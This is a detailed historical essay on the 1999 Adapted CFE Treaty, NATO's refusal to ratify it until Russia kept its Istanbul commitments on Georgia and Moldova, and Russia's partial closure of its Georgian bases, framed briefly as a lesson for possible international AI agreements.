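# NATO's refusal to ratify the Adapted CFE Treaty until Russia left Georgia and Moldova, and what it implies for AI agreements

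## The 1990 force limits, their 1999 revision and the promises made at Istanbul

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) of November 1990 capped the tanks, artillery and aircraft that NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact could keep between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. In November 1999 its thirty parties signed a revised version, the Adapted Treaty, at a summit in Istanbul. Russia promised at the same summit to withdraw its forces from Moldova and reduce them in Georgia, and the NATO states then refused to ratify the Adapted Treaty until Russia had kept these promises. Russia called the condition artificial, suspended the 1990 treaty in 2007 and left it in 2023, and the revised limits never took effect.

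Diplomats call such a condition linkage, meaning that one side makes its action on one matter, here ratification, depend on what the other side does about a different matter. Governments discussing limits on AI could do the same by delaying a cap on computing power until they settle a dispute over chips, trade or Taiwan, or they could negotiate the two separately.

### What the 1990 Treaty limited

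Twenty-two states, sixteen from NATO and six from the Warsaw Pact, signed the *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1990) in Paris. Their main aim was to prevent a surprise attack, which requires a lot of heavy equipment close to the front, so they limited five types of weapon, known together as treaty-limited equipment. Each alliance could hold 20,000 battle tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters, and its members divided these totals among themselves. No single country could hold more than about a third of the combined total for both alliances. For tanks the limit was 13,300, which only the Soviet Union could realistically have exceeded.

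States had forty months from the treaty's entry into force to destroy or convert their surplus. They also had to report their holdings to one another and accept inspectors. *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, Graef's chapter in the 2024 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, puts the equipment destroyed at more than 70,000 pieces. Some counts are closer to 50,000, depending on the years they cover.

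The treaty also limited where the equipment could be stationed. It drew zones around the centre of Europe, with the tightest limits in Germany, Poland and their near neighbours. Each alliance could have no more than 7,500 tanks in active units there. Separate flank limits covered the northern and southern edges of the treaty area, from Norway and the Leningrad region down to Turkey and the Caucasus. Each alliance could have up to 4,700 tanks, 5,900 armoured combat vehicles and 6,000 artillery pieces in active units on the flanks. Georgia and Moldova, both still Soviet republics, were in the flank zone.

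The flank limits had one exception. An alliance could temporarily send an extra 459 tanks, 723 armoured combat vehicles and 420 artillery pieces to its flank members, but no more than a third of each to any one country. One country could therefore receive at most 153 extra tanks, 241 armoured combat vehicles and 140 artillery pieces, the same figures Russia and Georgia used at Istanbul nine years later.

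### Why limits between two blocs stopped making sense

By the time the 1990 Treaty entered into force in November 1992, the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union had dissolved. Eight successor states divided the Soviet quota: Armenia, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Moldova, Russia and Ukraine. Czechoslovakia's split soon afterwards brought the number of parties to thirty, up from twenty-two original signatories.

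The limits still applied to two blocs, one of which no longer existed. The treaty listed the members of each "group of States Parties" by name, so Poland's tanks counted towards the eastern total whatever alliance Poland belonged to. If Poland joined NATO, the alliance would gain Poland's army while its original sixteen members kept their whole allowance. The limits would then no longer serve their purpose of keeping the two alliances equal.

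Russia and Ukraine, for their part, complained that the flank limits now restricted where they could move equipment inside their own borders. The parties eased this restriction in 1996 by redrawing the flank zone. According to Graef, a full revision became urgent because NATO decided in December 1996 to invite former Warsaw Pact members to accession talks. Negotiations on the treaty began early in 1997. The Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland joined NATO in March 1999, eight months before the negotiators finished.

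### National and territorial ceilings

The Adapted Treaty dropped the two groups and gave each country two kinds of limit. A national ceiling caps the equipment a country owns anywhere in the treaty area. A territorial ceiling caps the total ground equipment on a country's territory, including foreign equipment.

Germany had a national ceiling of 3,444 tanks and a territorial ceiling of 4,704, so allies could have stationed another 1,260 there even with every permitted German tank at home. Poland's ceilings were both 1,730, so each foreign tank stationed there permanently would have reduced by one the number of Polish tanks allowed on Polish soil. The United States had no territory in the treaty area, so it had a national ceiling of 1,812 tanks but no territorial ceiling. Most countries set their two ceilings equal, according to *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty*, an overview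 of both treaties by the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington. Russia had also asked for territorial ceilings on aircraft and helicopters, but NATO refused.

A state could raise a ceiling only if another state lowered its own by the same amount, so the totals could not rise. For exercises and emergencies, a country could temporarily exceed its territorial ceiling by 153 tanks, 241 armoured combat vehicles and 140 artillery pieces. Countries outside the old flank zone could exceed theirs by three times as much in exceptional circumstances, but Georgia and Moldova had only the smaller allowance. The negotiators never defined "temporary". They kept part of the flank limits, as lower ceilings within parts of Russia and in Ukraine's Odessa region.

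The new limits would have required few real cuts from NATO. The Arms Control Association puts the combined limit for the 22 NATO members in the treaty at 101,697 pieces of equipment under the old rules and 92,678 under the new ones, and those members reported only 61,281 in January 2007. The Adapted Treaty's benefit was that it set limits for individual countries and let new ones join. The 1990 Treaty did not allow new countries to join, so, to Russia's considerable concern, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia had no arms limits when they joined NATO in 2004 and could not apply for any until the Adapted Treaty was in force.

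### Host-state consent

Host-state consent is the rule that foreign forces may stay in a country only if that country agrees. The 1990 Treaty already required the host's agreement, in a proviso to a paragraph on where members of the same alliance could place their equipment, but it did not specify when or in what form the host should give it.

Article I(3) of the Adapted Treaty turned the proviso into a general rule. The Dutch government, which keeps the treaty's official records, printed the revised text in its treaty series (Tractatenblad's *Verdrag inzake Conventionele Strijdkrachten in Europa*). Under it, one party's treaty-limited equipment may be on another's territory only in line with international law and with "the explicit consent of the host State Party" or under a resolution of the UN Security Council. The host has to consent beforehand, and the consent "must continue to be in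 effect", so a government can withdraw consent that it or a predecessor gave. The rule covers exercises, temporary deployments and equipment in transit as well as permanent bases. Hosts show their consent in the notifications that all parties receive, so every party could see if a foreign tank had no matching notification.

For Georgia and Moldova this was the most important part of the revision. Both still had Russian units on their soil, left over from the Soviet army. At Istanbul, Moldova told the other parties that its constitution prohibited any foreign military presence, and it gave up even the right to receive temporary deployments. Had the Adapted Treaty entered into force, any Russian tank in Moldova would have been a violation. But Article I(3) covers only the five types of equipment that the treaty counts, so it does not apply to soldiers with rifles or to ammunition depots.

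### Three documents from one summit

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) hosted the summit. Its members include nearly every European state, the former Soviet republics, the United States and Canada. The OSCE's *Istanbul Document 1999* (1999) contains the three texts adopted at the summit that matter for what followed. They differ in who agreed to them and in whether they could create legal obligations.

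The Agreement on Adaptation is the treaty itself, signed by the thirty parties on 19 November 1999, and it would legally bind them once it entered into force. It contains the ceilings and the consent rule, but it names no Russian base and gives no date for any withdrawal. Its closest reference to either is a line in the preamble, where the parties take note of the Final Act and of the statements some of them had made about "their political commitments".

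Under its Article 31, the agreement would take effect ten days after all thirty parties had deposited their ratifications with the Dutch government, and until then the 1990 Treaty would continue unchanged. Any party could therefore hold up the whole revision, including Georgia, Moldova and Iceland, which had a ceiling of zero in every category but as much power to delay as the United States. The parties did not arrange to apply the agreement provisionally in the meantime, as they had done with the 1990 Treaty from 17 July 1992 until it entered into force on 9 November (Dutch Treaty Database, *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*).

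When they signed the agreement, the same thirty states adopted a second text, the OSCE's *Final Act of the Conference of the States Parties to the Treaty* (1999). It has fourteen annexed statements by states. In most of them, Germany, Belarus, Ukraine and Central European countries offer to lower their ceilings or not to raise them. In one, Russia promises restraint around Kaliningrad, its exclave on the Baltic. Annex 14 is a joint statement by Russia and Georgia about the Russian bases in Georgia. In the main text, Russia also makes a promise about equipment in Moldova.

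The third text, the OSCE's *Istanbul Summit Declaration* (1999), comes from the leaders of all the OSCE states, including some, such as Albania and Croatia, that were not parties to the 1990 Treaty. It covers many subjects, including Kosovo and Central Asia. Paragraph 19 contains the promise to withdraw all Russian forces from Moldova.

The Final Act and the Declaration are politically binding but are not treaties, so the states made public promises without taking on obligations under treaty law. This applies both to Russia's promises on Georgia and Moldova, known as the Istanbul commitments, and to the promise all thirty states made in the Final Act "to move forward expeditiously to facilitate completion of national ratification procedures". The Final Act does not explicitly make ratification conditional on the Russian withdrawals, but it records Russia's promises and the ratification promise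 within a few paragraphs of each other, along with a plan to review them in May 2001. Russia and NATO later disagreed over whether these promises formed a single bargain.

### What Russia promised

| Country | Promise | Deadline | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | Cut Russian equipment to at most 153 tanks, 241 armoured combat vehicles and 140 artillery systems | 31 December 2000 | Final Act, Annex 14 |
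| Georgia | Remove or dispose of treaty-limited equipment at the Vaziani and Gudauta bases and the Tbilisi repair works | 31 December 2000 | Final Act, Annex 14 |
| Georgia | Close the Vaziani and Gudauta bases | 1 July 2001 | Final Act, Annex 14 |
| Georgia | Finish talks with Georgia on how long, and on what terms, the Batumi and Akhalkalaki bases would operate | During 2000 | Final Act, Annex 14 |
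| Moldova | Withdraw or destroy all treaty-limited equipment | End of 2001 | Final Act, main text |
| Moldova | Withdraw all Russian forces | End of 2002 | Summit Declaration, paragraph 19 |

Russia promised to withdraw all its forces from Moldova by the end of 2002, but it made no such promise to Georgia. It agreed to close two of its four bases there. For the other two, Batumi on the Black Sea coast and Akhalkalaki in the south, it agreed only to negotiate with Georgia. The talks had a deadline, but Russia set no date for closing the two bases.

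Annex 14 gave Russia a right to stay at those two bases for the time being. Georgia agreed to grant it a "basic temporary deployment" there, the treaty's term for the allowance shown in the first row of the table: 153 tanks, 241 armoured combat vehicles and 140 artillery pieces above a territorial ceiling. This also helped Georgia, whose own ceilings were 220 tanks, 220 armoured combat vehicles and 285 artillery pieces. If the Russian equipment had counted against them, there would have been little room left for a Georgian army.

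At Istanbul, Russia committed to withdraw completely from Moldova but not from Georgia, a difference that later accounts often miss. Graef writes that the commitments included the complete withdrawal of Russia's remaining forces and weapons from both countries. The Arms Control Association likewise describes pledges to withdraw weapons and forces from Georgia and Moldova without separating the two. The difference matters for judging whether Russia kept its word, because a Russian garrison at Batumi in 2003 did not in itself breach Annex 14, but one in Moldova that year plainly breached the commitment recorded in paragraph 19.

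The Moldovan promise also left unclear whether Russian peacekeepers had to leave. Russian troops in Moldova were in Transdniestria, a breakaway strip of land along the Ukrainian border, and some of them served in a joint peacekeeping force with Moldovan and Transdniestrian soldiers. In paragraph 18 of the OSCE declaration, the leaders noted "the positive role of the joint peacekeeping forces". In paragraph 19 they welcomed Russia's commitment to complete the withdrawal of "the Russian forces", with no exception for peacekeepers. They did not make the withdrawal depend on a settlement of Transdniestria's status, and they acknowledged that there had been no tangible movement on that question.

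### Who ratified

Four of the thirty states ratified the Agreement on Adaptation, but only three deposited their instruments of ratification. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* entry lists deposits by Belarus on 4 October 2000, Kazakhstan on 14 November 2003 and Russia on 6 December 2004. Ukraine ratified at home but never deposited its instrument, so the official record lists it only as a signatory.

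Russia deposited its ratification with a statement by the State Duma, the lower house of its parliament, accusing NATO members of inventing pretexts for delay. The Duma also said that Russia would honour the political commitments it had made in the negotiations provided that all the other parties honoured theirs under the Final Act, including the commitment to ratify quickly. By the end of 2004, both sides had publicly said that they would meet their commitments only if the other side did too.

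The other twenty-six signatories never ratified. Twenty-two of them were NATO members by 2004: the nineteen members from 1999, plus Bulgaria, Romania and Slovakia. The remaining four were Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia and Moldova. Article 31 required all thirty signatories to ratify before the Adapted Treaty could enter into force, so even if every NATO member had ratified, these four would still have had to ratify and Ukraine would still have had to deposit its ratification.

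## How ratification came to depend on Russian withdrawal, 1995–2006

The demand that Russian troops leave Moldova and Georgia took shape in the US Congress years before anyone drafted the Adapted Treaty, and at first it had no connection with the 1990 Treaty. Ulrich Kühn's *From Capitol Hill to Istanbul* (2009) traces it to late 1993, when senators of both parties began to fear that Russia was returning to imperial habits. President Yeltsin had just shelled his own parliament, and a new military doctrine allowed the army to operate in other former Soviet republics if Russia's security was at stake. Congress required the Clinton administration to report on the Russian army's part in conflicts in five of those republics, including Georgia and Moldova. Some members wanted to cut aid to Russia until its troops left Moldova and the Baltic states. In October 1994, resolutions in both houses urged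 Russia to carry out a withdrawal agreement it had negotiated with Moldova that year.

In July 1995 William Cohen, a Republican senator, proposed that the president report to Congress on whether Russia was honouring its agreement with Moldova, but his amendment did not reach the final act. In September he proposed the report again, as an amendment to the 1996 foreign aid bill, and this time added Russian compliance with the 1990 Treaty to what it would cover. This version became law. Another of his amendments, on the flank limits, also became law. Russia was exceeding those limits because of its war in Chechnya. The amendment urged the United States to insist on full compliance, and stated that the treaty already gave Russia adequate means to meet its military needs on the flanks.

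Kühn infers that Cohen saw Moldova and Chechnya as separate problems because he dealt with them in separate amendments, though both amendments relied on the same treaty. Cohen may have wanted to protect the treaty, to help Moldova become fully sovereign, or to prepare the way for NATO's enlargement, but Kühn admits he cannot verify any of these motives. The same foreign aid act gives some support to the enlargement motive, since it listed Moldova among the countries that might one day qualify for NATO. Fifteen months later, Clinton appointed Cohen Secretary of Defense. Kühn thinks Cohen probably still had Moldova in mind during the 1999 negotiations, but cites no record of what Cohen did in them.

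### The Senate's fourteen conditions

Congress gained leverage in 1997, when the Senate had to approve the 1996 agreement that relaxed Russia's flank limits. The Clinton administration had argued that simple majorities in both houses would be enough, but Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and Senator William Roth insisted on the two-thirds Senate vote required for treaties. Clinton sent the agreement to the Senate in April, about five weeks before the parties' deadline of 15 May. Missing the deadline would endanger the talks on adapting the 1990 Treaty, and with them the understanding between NATO and Russia about enlargement.

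In Kühn's view, Clinton used the deadline to hurry the senators, and the committee used it against him by attaching fourteen conditions when there was no time left to dispute them. John Kerry, a Democrat, thought some of the conditions showed "a degree of fear and anxiety", but let them pass because he wanted the flank agreement approved. His colleague Joe Biden asked officials, "did you sell out the Caucasus in order to get Poland in?" They denied it. The committee voted 17 to 0 for the agreement, and the full Senate voted 100 to 0 on 14 May. The agreement entered into force the next day, as Walkling reported in *CFE 'Flank' Accord Enters into Force; Senate Warns Russia on Deployments*.

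The Congressional Record (1997) prints the conditions as the committee sent them to the Senate on 9 May, with a clause making them "binding upon the President". Four of the conditions concern Russian troops abroad.

Under Condition 1, nothing in the flank agreement was to change the existing American policy of seeking the "immediate and complete withdrawal" of Russian forces from any former Soviet republic that had not fully agreed to host them.

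Under condition 2, the Secretary of State was to open talks, "as a priority matter", to get such forces out of countries that were parties to the treaty. The committee's report named Moldova. Before completing ratification, Clinton also had to certify that the United States and its fifteen allies had issued a joint statement on host-state consent, which he did in his *Message to the Congress on Conditions to the Flank Document* (1997). In the statement, the sixteen governments affirmed that the flank agreement gave nobody a right to station or temporarily deploy treaty-limited equipment in another country without its "freely expressed consent". All of NATO's members therefore endorsed the principle two and a half years before Istanbul because the US Senate required it.

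Condition 3 limited what American diplomats could do when Russia negotiated with its neighbours, as the flank agreement allowed, for temporary deployments and shares of their equipment quotas. Senators worried that Washington would press the smaller countries to accept. In any such talks between Russia and Moldova, Ukraine, Azerbaijan or Georgia, the United States could therefore defend only sovereign equality and these countries' right to refuse Russia's requests or set terms.

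In Condition 5, the Senate declared that the treaty was in America's interest only if all parties complied strictly, and said it would judge them by "performance and not by efforts, intentions, or commitments to comply". It asked for briefings at least four times a year and an annual compliance report. The Secretary of State also had to report every year from January 1998 on the talks about Russian withdrawal and any measures agreed, so the subject would keep coming back to the Senate regardless of the administration's other priorities.

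A further condition, number 11, committed the United States to interpreting "temporary deployment" as lasting "days or weeks or, at most, several months, but not years". This later made the Istanbul bargain awkward, because the temporary deployment that Georgia granted Russia there had no such time limit.

In his *Message to the Senate on Conditions to the Flank Document* (1997), Clinton objected to seven of the fourteen conditions, including conditions 2 and 3. He wrote that the seven were attempts to direct powers that the Constitution gives to the president alone, and he called the limit on diplomacy in condition 3 "a particularly clear example". He said he would interpret them in line with his own authority, but he also promised, "I will implement the Conditions in the resolution."

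The fourteen conditions required the administration to seek withdrawals and report on them, but did not make the approval of any later treaty depend on the result. Condition 6 limited the Senate's consent to the flank agreement and its associated documents. Helms made that link to the Adapted Treaty himself, in a letter two years later. Kühn calls the conditions the turning point in American policy and the source of the Istanbul commitments, which is a stronger claim than their text supports.

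### Helms's letters and the bargain of 1999

By then Georgia had joined Moldova on the senators' list. Kühn attributes this to oil, since American officials and members of Congress were promoting a pipeline from Azerbaijan to Turkey that would pass through Georgia and avoid Russia and Iran. When fighting resumed in Abkhazia, Georgia's breakaway region, in early 1998, Senator Sam Brownback accused the Russian peacekeepers there of prolonging the conflict and asked the administration to demand their removal.

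The adaptation talks had meanwhile produced nothing on withdrawal. Helms wrote to Clinton on 3 February 1999 that many senators would regard a treaty concluded without a withdrawal deal as "a failure to discharge the principal duty" they had given him in 1997. He called dealing with their concerns "absolutely essential to secure support for the adapted treaty". His letter is the earliest document Kühn quotes that makes the Senate's approval of the Adapted Treaty depend on Russian withdrawal.

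Eight weeks later, on 30 March, the thirty parties agreed on the outline of the Adapted Treaty, and this time they addressed both countries. The Arms Control Association described a trade in which Russia could keep 2,140 armoured combat vehicles in the reduced flank zone, up from 1,380. In return, Russia would cut its treaty-limited equipment in Georgia, withdraw it from Moldova, and give up temporary deployments of armoured vehicles in the zone. Kühn suspects that American pressure led to the Russian concession but could not establish how much Helms contributed. Under the parties' decision, which Kühn quotes, the arrangements would take effect "at the entry into force of the new Treaty" or at a time specified in it. So Russia's withdrawals were part of the negotiation by the spring of 1999, but the parties had not agreed that the withdrawals must come before ratification.

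Helms was not satisfied, and told Clinton in another letter that the Senate would use the fourteen conditions as "the yardstick" for any adapted treaty. In September, Russia began its second war in Chechnya and moved more equipment into the North Caucasus. According to the Arms Control Association's *CFE Adapted at OSCE Summit in Istanbul*, Helms sent two letters before the summit advising Clinton not to sign. He cited the war, the flank limits and the Russian deployments in Georgia and Moldova, and warned that a treaty that did not constrain Russia would have "little chance of winning the Senate's approval". The White House had reason to believe him, since he had just helped defeat the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in the Senate on 13 October.

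Administration officials were using similar language by then. Stephen Sestanovich, who handled the former Soviet republics at the State Department, told the Senate committee on 4 November that Georgia and Moldova were still negotiating with Russia. "If those negotiations are a success, then the treaty will be a success," he said. Russia settled its withdrawal schedules with the two countries on the eve of the summit. According to the Arms Control Association, the Russian pledges and the other political commitments in the Final Act made it possible to sign the Adapted Treaty.

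### How the wording changed

Clinton set out his terms on the day the treaty was signed, in his *Statement on the Agreement Modifying the Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty* (1999). NATO's defence ministers gave theirs in a *Final Communiqué* (1999) on 2 December, and the foreign ministers repeated the passage word for word in their own *Final Communiqué* (1999) on 15 December. Ministers revised the passage twice in 2000. NATO's leaders changed it substantially in the *Prague Summit Declaration* (2002) and returned to it at the Istanbul and Riga summits. The Georgian news site Civil.ge quoted the Istanbul text in *NATO Urges Russia to Implement 1999 Commitments for Troop Withdrawal*, and Kühn describes the Riga text.

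| Date | Condition for ratification or entry into force | Treatment of Georgia and Moldova |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 1999, Clinton | Russian forces "reduced to the flank levels set forth in the adapted treaty" | No mention of withdrawals |
| 2 and 15 December 1999, NATO | "compliance by all States Parties with the Treaty's limitations" | Ministers welcome Russia's withdrawal agreements |
| 24 May 2000, NATO | Compliance with agreed equipment levels, "consistent with the commitments contained in the CFE Final Act" | Ministers "look for early and effective implementation" |
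| 15 December 2000, NATO | Compliance with agreed levels "and consistent with the commitments contained in the CFE Final Act" | Ministers expect "no less timely and effective fulfillment" by the Istanbul deadlines |
| 21 November 2002, NATO | "swift fulfilment of the outstanding Istanbul commitments on Georgia and Moldova" | Now the whole condition |
| 28 June 2004, NATO | "fulfilment of the remaining Istanbul commitments" on both countries | Ministers and leaders also call on Russia and Georgia to resume talks |
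| November 2006, NATO | The established phrase about the Istanbul commitments | Unchanged |

Clinton named only one test, the flank levels. He mentioned Georgia and Moldova only as countries that would benefit from the stronger rule on host-state consent. In December 1999, NATO's ministers mentioned the withdrawals, but only to welcome them. They then turned to the flanks, and the only requirement they stated for entry into force was compliance with the treaty's limits.

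At least one ally had already gone further. On the day of signature, Italy's prime minister, Massimo D'Alema, said that ratification "by everyone and not just by the United States" depended on Russia honouring its commitments to withdraw from Georgia and Moldova. PBS NewsHour's *54 Countries Adopt New Security Charter* (1999) quoted him alongside Clinton, who promised to delay the treaty only over the North Caucasus.

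In Florence in May 2000, ministers added the phrase "the commitments contained in the CFE Final Act", which could have meant the withdrawals or Russia's promise on the flanks. The second reading is possible because the Final Act records a Russian commitment "to agreed levels of armaments and equipment", nearly the words that ministers used in the same sentence. They asked for the withdrawals separately and less firmly, and applied the words "if entry into force is to be possible" only to the reduction in flank levels.

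In December 2000, NATO ministers made it clear that ratification depended on Russian withdrawal. They wrote of "ratification by our governments" where they had previously written of entry into force, which showed that NATO's own parliaments were the ones waiting. They also placed an "and" before the Final Act commitments, making these a second requirement alongside the equipment levels. The next paragraph defined the commitments as the reduction and withdrawal of Russian forces from Georgia and Moldova on the Istanbul timetable. The ministers complained of "little tangible progress" in Moldova. They claimed to have made the condition clear "ever since Istanbul", though their communiqués of a year earlier had only welcomed the withdrawals.

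Chechnya was still the larger obstacle to ratification in 2000. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, described ratification as "virtually deadlocked" over Russia's non-compliance there and listed the pledges on Georgia and Moldova as an additional concern.

### Russia returns to the flank limits

Even before the second Chechen war, Russia had exceeded its limits in the reduced flank zone by more than 260 tanks, 1,500 armoured combat vehicles and 200 artillery pieces. The war increased the excess. Russia kept the other parties informed of its numbers and promised that the breach would be temporary.

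At the end of 2001 it declared that it was back within the limits. Dunay, in *Either Bring the Adapted CFE Treaty into Force or Do Not*, gives the Russian figures:

| Equipment in the flank zone | Russia's declared holdings, end of 2001 | Adapted Treaty limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 1,294 | 1,300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 2,044 | 2,140 |
| Artillery pieces | 1,557 | 1,680 |

These limits came from the Adapted Treaty, which was not yet in force. The 1996 flank agreement, which was in force, allowed Russia only 1,380 armoured vehicles in the zone, and Russia would still have exceeded that limit by 664. But Clinton had chosen the Adapted Treaty's levels as his test in 1999, and according to Dunay the parties had accepted the new rules in practice.

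Nobody could check the figures on the ground, because Russia had granted none of the inspections that the other parties requested in the region by the time Dunay wrote. He suspected that the countries offering to inspect Chechnya were better off without a visit, since no one could guarantee their inspectors' safety. He also warned that Russia might exceed the limits again. After Chechen gunmen took hostages in Moscow in autumn 2002, the defence minister announced a larger operation in Chechnya, and President Putin had to deny that the war would escalate. Dunay still concluded that the war was no longer a good enough reason to withhold ratification.

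NATO's leaders evidently agreed. At Prague in November 2002 they welcomed "the significant results" of Russia's effort to bring its flank forces down "to agreed levels". They then asked for the Istanbul commitments on Georgia and Moldova to be met, which they wrote "will create the conditions" for ratification. Russia had met the condition that Clinton set in 1999, but the NATO states still did not ratify.

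American officials had been preparing this position since at least June 2001, when the State Department's spokesman, Richard Boucher, said that ratification required verifiable compliance with the limits, consistent with the Final Act and the Summit Declaration. The Summit Declaration contained Russia's promise to remove all its forces from Moldova. That November the US ambassador to the OSCE raised the issue of Russian stockpiles in Moldova. In December 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell said more bluntly that fulfilment of the Istanbul commitments was "a prerequisite for us to move forward on ratification".

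Georgia and Moldova also wanted the condition. At a review conference in 2001, Georgia's delegation said its parliament would not ratify unless Russia fully carried out its promises. Moldova made a similar statement. Either country could have blocked the Adapted Treaty by refusing to ratify, even if NATO had dropped its condition.

### Disagreement inside NATO

The communiqués required consensus, so most of the allies' differences don't appear in them. Kühn found some evidence of these differences in the German government's annual disarmament reports to parliament. In the report published in April 2002, the government wrote, in his translation, that "some States insist on fulfillment of these non-CFE relevant obligations" from the Final Act. It was describing the demand as other countries' policy and as unrelated to the treaty. In the next report, from June 2003, it wrote that NATO's members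 could envisage ratification only once Russia had fulfilled its outstanding commitments on Georgia and Moldova.

The Prague summit took place between the two reports, and Kühn infers from their contrast that the allies had disagreed until then. But Germany had already joined the December 2000 communiqué, which referred to ratification and the Final Act commitments, so its 2002 report departed from a text it had approved sixteen months earlier. German officials may have regarded that text as a concession to Washington, or they may have read it more loosely than the Americans did, but the reports alone don't show which.

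Germany kept looking for a way around the condition. Its delegation tried to loosen the link between ratification and withdrawal at the OSCE's ministerial meeting in Ljubljana in December 2005, and again at the treaty's review conference in Vienna in May and June 2006. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *NATO and GUAM Countries Hold Firm at CFE Treaty Review Conference* reports that a few delegations wanted to soften NATO's draft of the final document, and that the Germans offered the Russians a compromise text of their own. Romania, Moldova's western neighbour, argued hardest for keeping the link, with American encouragement. Russia then rejected the German text, so the allies did not have to decide on it.

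The same article, which strongly favours the condition, explains why its supporters would not drop it. Russia wanted the Adapted Treaty because it hoped for a say over NATO deployments between the Baltic and the Black Sea. Withholding ratification gave Russia a reason to leave Moldova and Georgia, but only until the allies ratified. This assumes that Russia wanted the treaty more than its remaining positions in the two countries. By 2006 Russia's chief delegate was already hinting that it might leave the 1990 Treaty instead.

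### Did NATO move the goalposts?

Kühn argues that the United States and NATO kept adding to their requirements. Clinton asked for compliance with the flank levels in 1999, and the alliance added the Final Act in 2000. After Russia had complied on the flanks, NATO made ratification depend on Russian withdrawal from Georgia and Moldova at its Prague summit. A Russian foreign ministry spokesman similarly complained in January 2003 that when the "pretext" of the flanks no longer worked, some NATO states had forgotten it and found another.

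The texts of 1999 give this charge some support. A Russian official who read Clinton's statement and the December communiqués could reasonably have expected ratification to follow once Russia complied with the flank limits. But neither Clinton nor NATO promised this. Clinton said he would submit the treaty "only" when Russia had reached the flank levels, and NATO said it could envisage entry into force "only" in a context of compliance. Both made compliance a necessary condition without saying it would be sufficient.

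The dates are harder to reconcile with the idea that the withdrawal condition was a substitute pretext. NATO tied ratification to the withdrawals in December 2000, when it could still object on the basis of the flank limits. Russia reported that it was within those limits a year later. Kühn's account does not discuss the December text, moving from the communiqué of May 2000 to the events of 2001 and 2002. His evidence about Helms also shows that Washington knew of the withdrawal demand nine months before the treaty was signed. At Prague, one of the two existing conditions lapsed because Russia had met it.

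NATO's account, in which it held Russia to the Final Act from the beginning, is right that Russia's promises to withdraw were closely connected to the treaty. Russia had obtained a higher limit on armoured vehicles in the same decision that provided for the withdrawals. The *Joint Statement of the Russian Federation and Georgia* (1999) opens by invoking that decision and confirming both countries' intention "to properly implement the adapted CFE Treaty". A White House fact sheet issued at the time described the Final Act as containing "political commitments related to the adapted CFE Treaty" (White House, 1999). Russia later claimed that its agreements with Georgia and Moldova had no bearing on the treaty, which is hard to reconcile with the joint statement it signed.

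Although the two promises were connected, the Final Act did not say whether Russian withdrawal had to come before ratification. D'Alema said on the day of signature that it did, as Helms had before him. NATO as a whole did not take this position until December 2000, about two weeks before Russia's first deadlines in Georgia expired. The condition therefore predated 2002, but ministers were wrong to claim that the alliance had made it clear from the start.

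The Prague declaration also left unclear what Russia had to do. It refers to "outstanding" commitments without listing them. Kühn reads it as demanding that Russia close its last two bases in Georgia and remove its ammunition and peacekeepers from Moldova. But at Istanbul Russia had agreed only to negotiate about those two bases, and in 2004 NATO called for the talks to resume. A Russian government willing to comply could not have told from these texts whether the allies would ratify once it agreed with Georgia on how long the bases would stay, or only after the last soldier had left.

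## Georgia: the Russian bases and their partial closure, 1999–2008

Russia had four bases in Georgia at the time of the Istanbul summit. By the end of 2007 it had handed over three of them, two of them ahead of schedule by about a year or less. It never gave up Gudauta, in Abkhazia, which Georgia had not controlled since the war of 1992–1993.

| Base | Who controlled the area | Russia's promise in 1999 | Outcome |
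|---|---|---|---|
| Vaziani, near Tbilisi | Georgia | Close by 1 July 2001 | Handed over 29 June 2001 |
| Gudauta, Abkhazia | Abkhaz separatists | Close by 1 July 2001 | Declared closed in 2001, but Russian troops stayed |
| Akhalkalaki, near the Turkish border | Georgia | Agree its terms and duration during 2000 | Handed over 27 June 2007 |
| Batumi, on the Black Sea | A defiant regional leader until 2004, then Georgia | Agree its terms and duration during 2000 | Handed over 13 November 2007 |

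### The equipment and Vaziani

Russia began by withdrawing equipment. In July 2000 it declared 141 tanks, 482 armoured combat vehicles and 166 artillery pieces in Georgia, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Reduces CFE-Limited Weapons in Georgia* (2000). It was already below the Annex 14 limit for tanks, but it had to remove half of the armoured vehicles and 26 artillery pieces by the end of the year. The first train left on 4 August. The United States authorised up to $10 million to help, and the OSCE set up a fund that Britain had proposed. Two more trains, each carrying about 45 weapons, left in December and brought Russia within all three limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian CFE-Limited Arms Leave Georgia*.

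Vaziani was a bigger concession. It lay some twenty kilometres from Tbilisi and had Russia's largest and best-equipped military airfield in the South Caucasus. Russia at first offered to close only part of the base and keep the airfield, but on 29 June 2001, two days before the deadline, it handed over the whole base. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington institute, judged in *Russian Military Hands over Vaziani Base to Georgia* (2001) that Russia had probably lost the ability to fly large numbers of troops into Georgia in a crisis. But most of Vaziani's roughly 1,500 soldiers moved to Batumi and Akhalkalaki, so the closure apparently did not reduce the number of Russian troops in the country. Georgia also agreed to accept up to 48 Russian military flights a year, free of charge, to supply those two bases.

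### Gudauta: closed, or renamed?

Russia missed the same deadline at Gudauta. It said that local people had blocked the troops' departure and that Georgia had not made the route safe. Georgia replied that Russia had refused other methods it had suggested, including destroying the weapons at the base, as Boese (2001) reported in *Russia Has Mixed Success With CFE Implementation*. A blockade is plausible, since the Abkhaz leaders wanted the Russians to stay or at least leave their equipment behind, but it does not explain why Russia rejected the alternatives.

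Some soldiers and equipment left the Gudauta base on 26 and 27 October. Russia had notified neither Georgia nor the OSCE, so no outsider could check how much had been withdrawn. The Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Keeps One Foot at Gudauta* (2001) put the remaining garrison at 600. Two weeks later the Russian Foreign Ministry announced that it had disbanded the base "not only de jure but de facto too", as reported in Interfax's *Russian military wraps up withdrawal from Gudauta*. The ministry added that peacekeepers would keep using some of the installations. The peacekeepers were Russian troops serving in Abkhazia under the Commonwealth of Independent States, a grouping of former Soviet republics.

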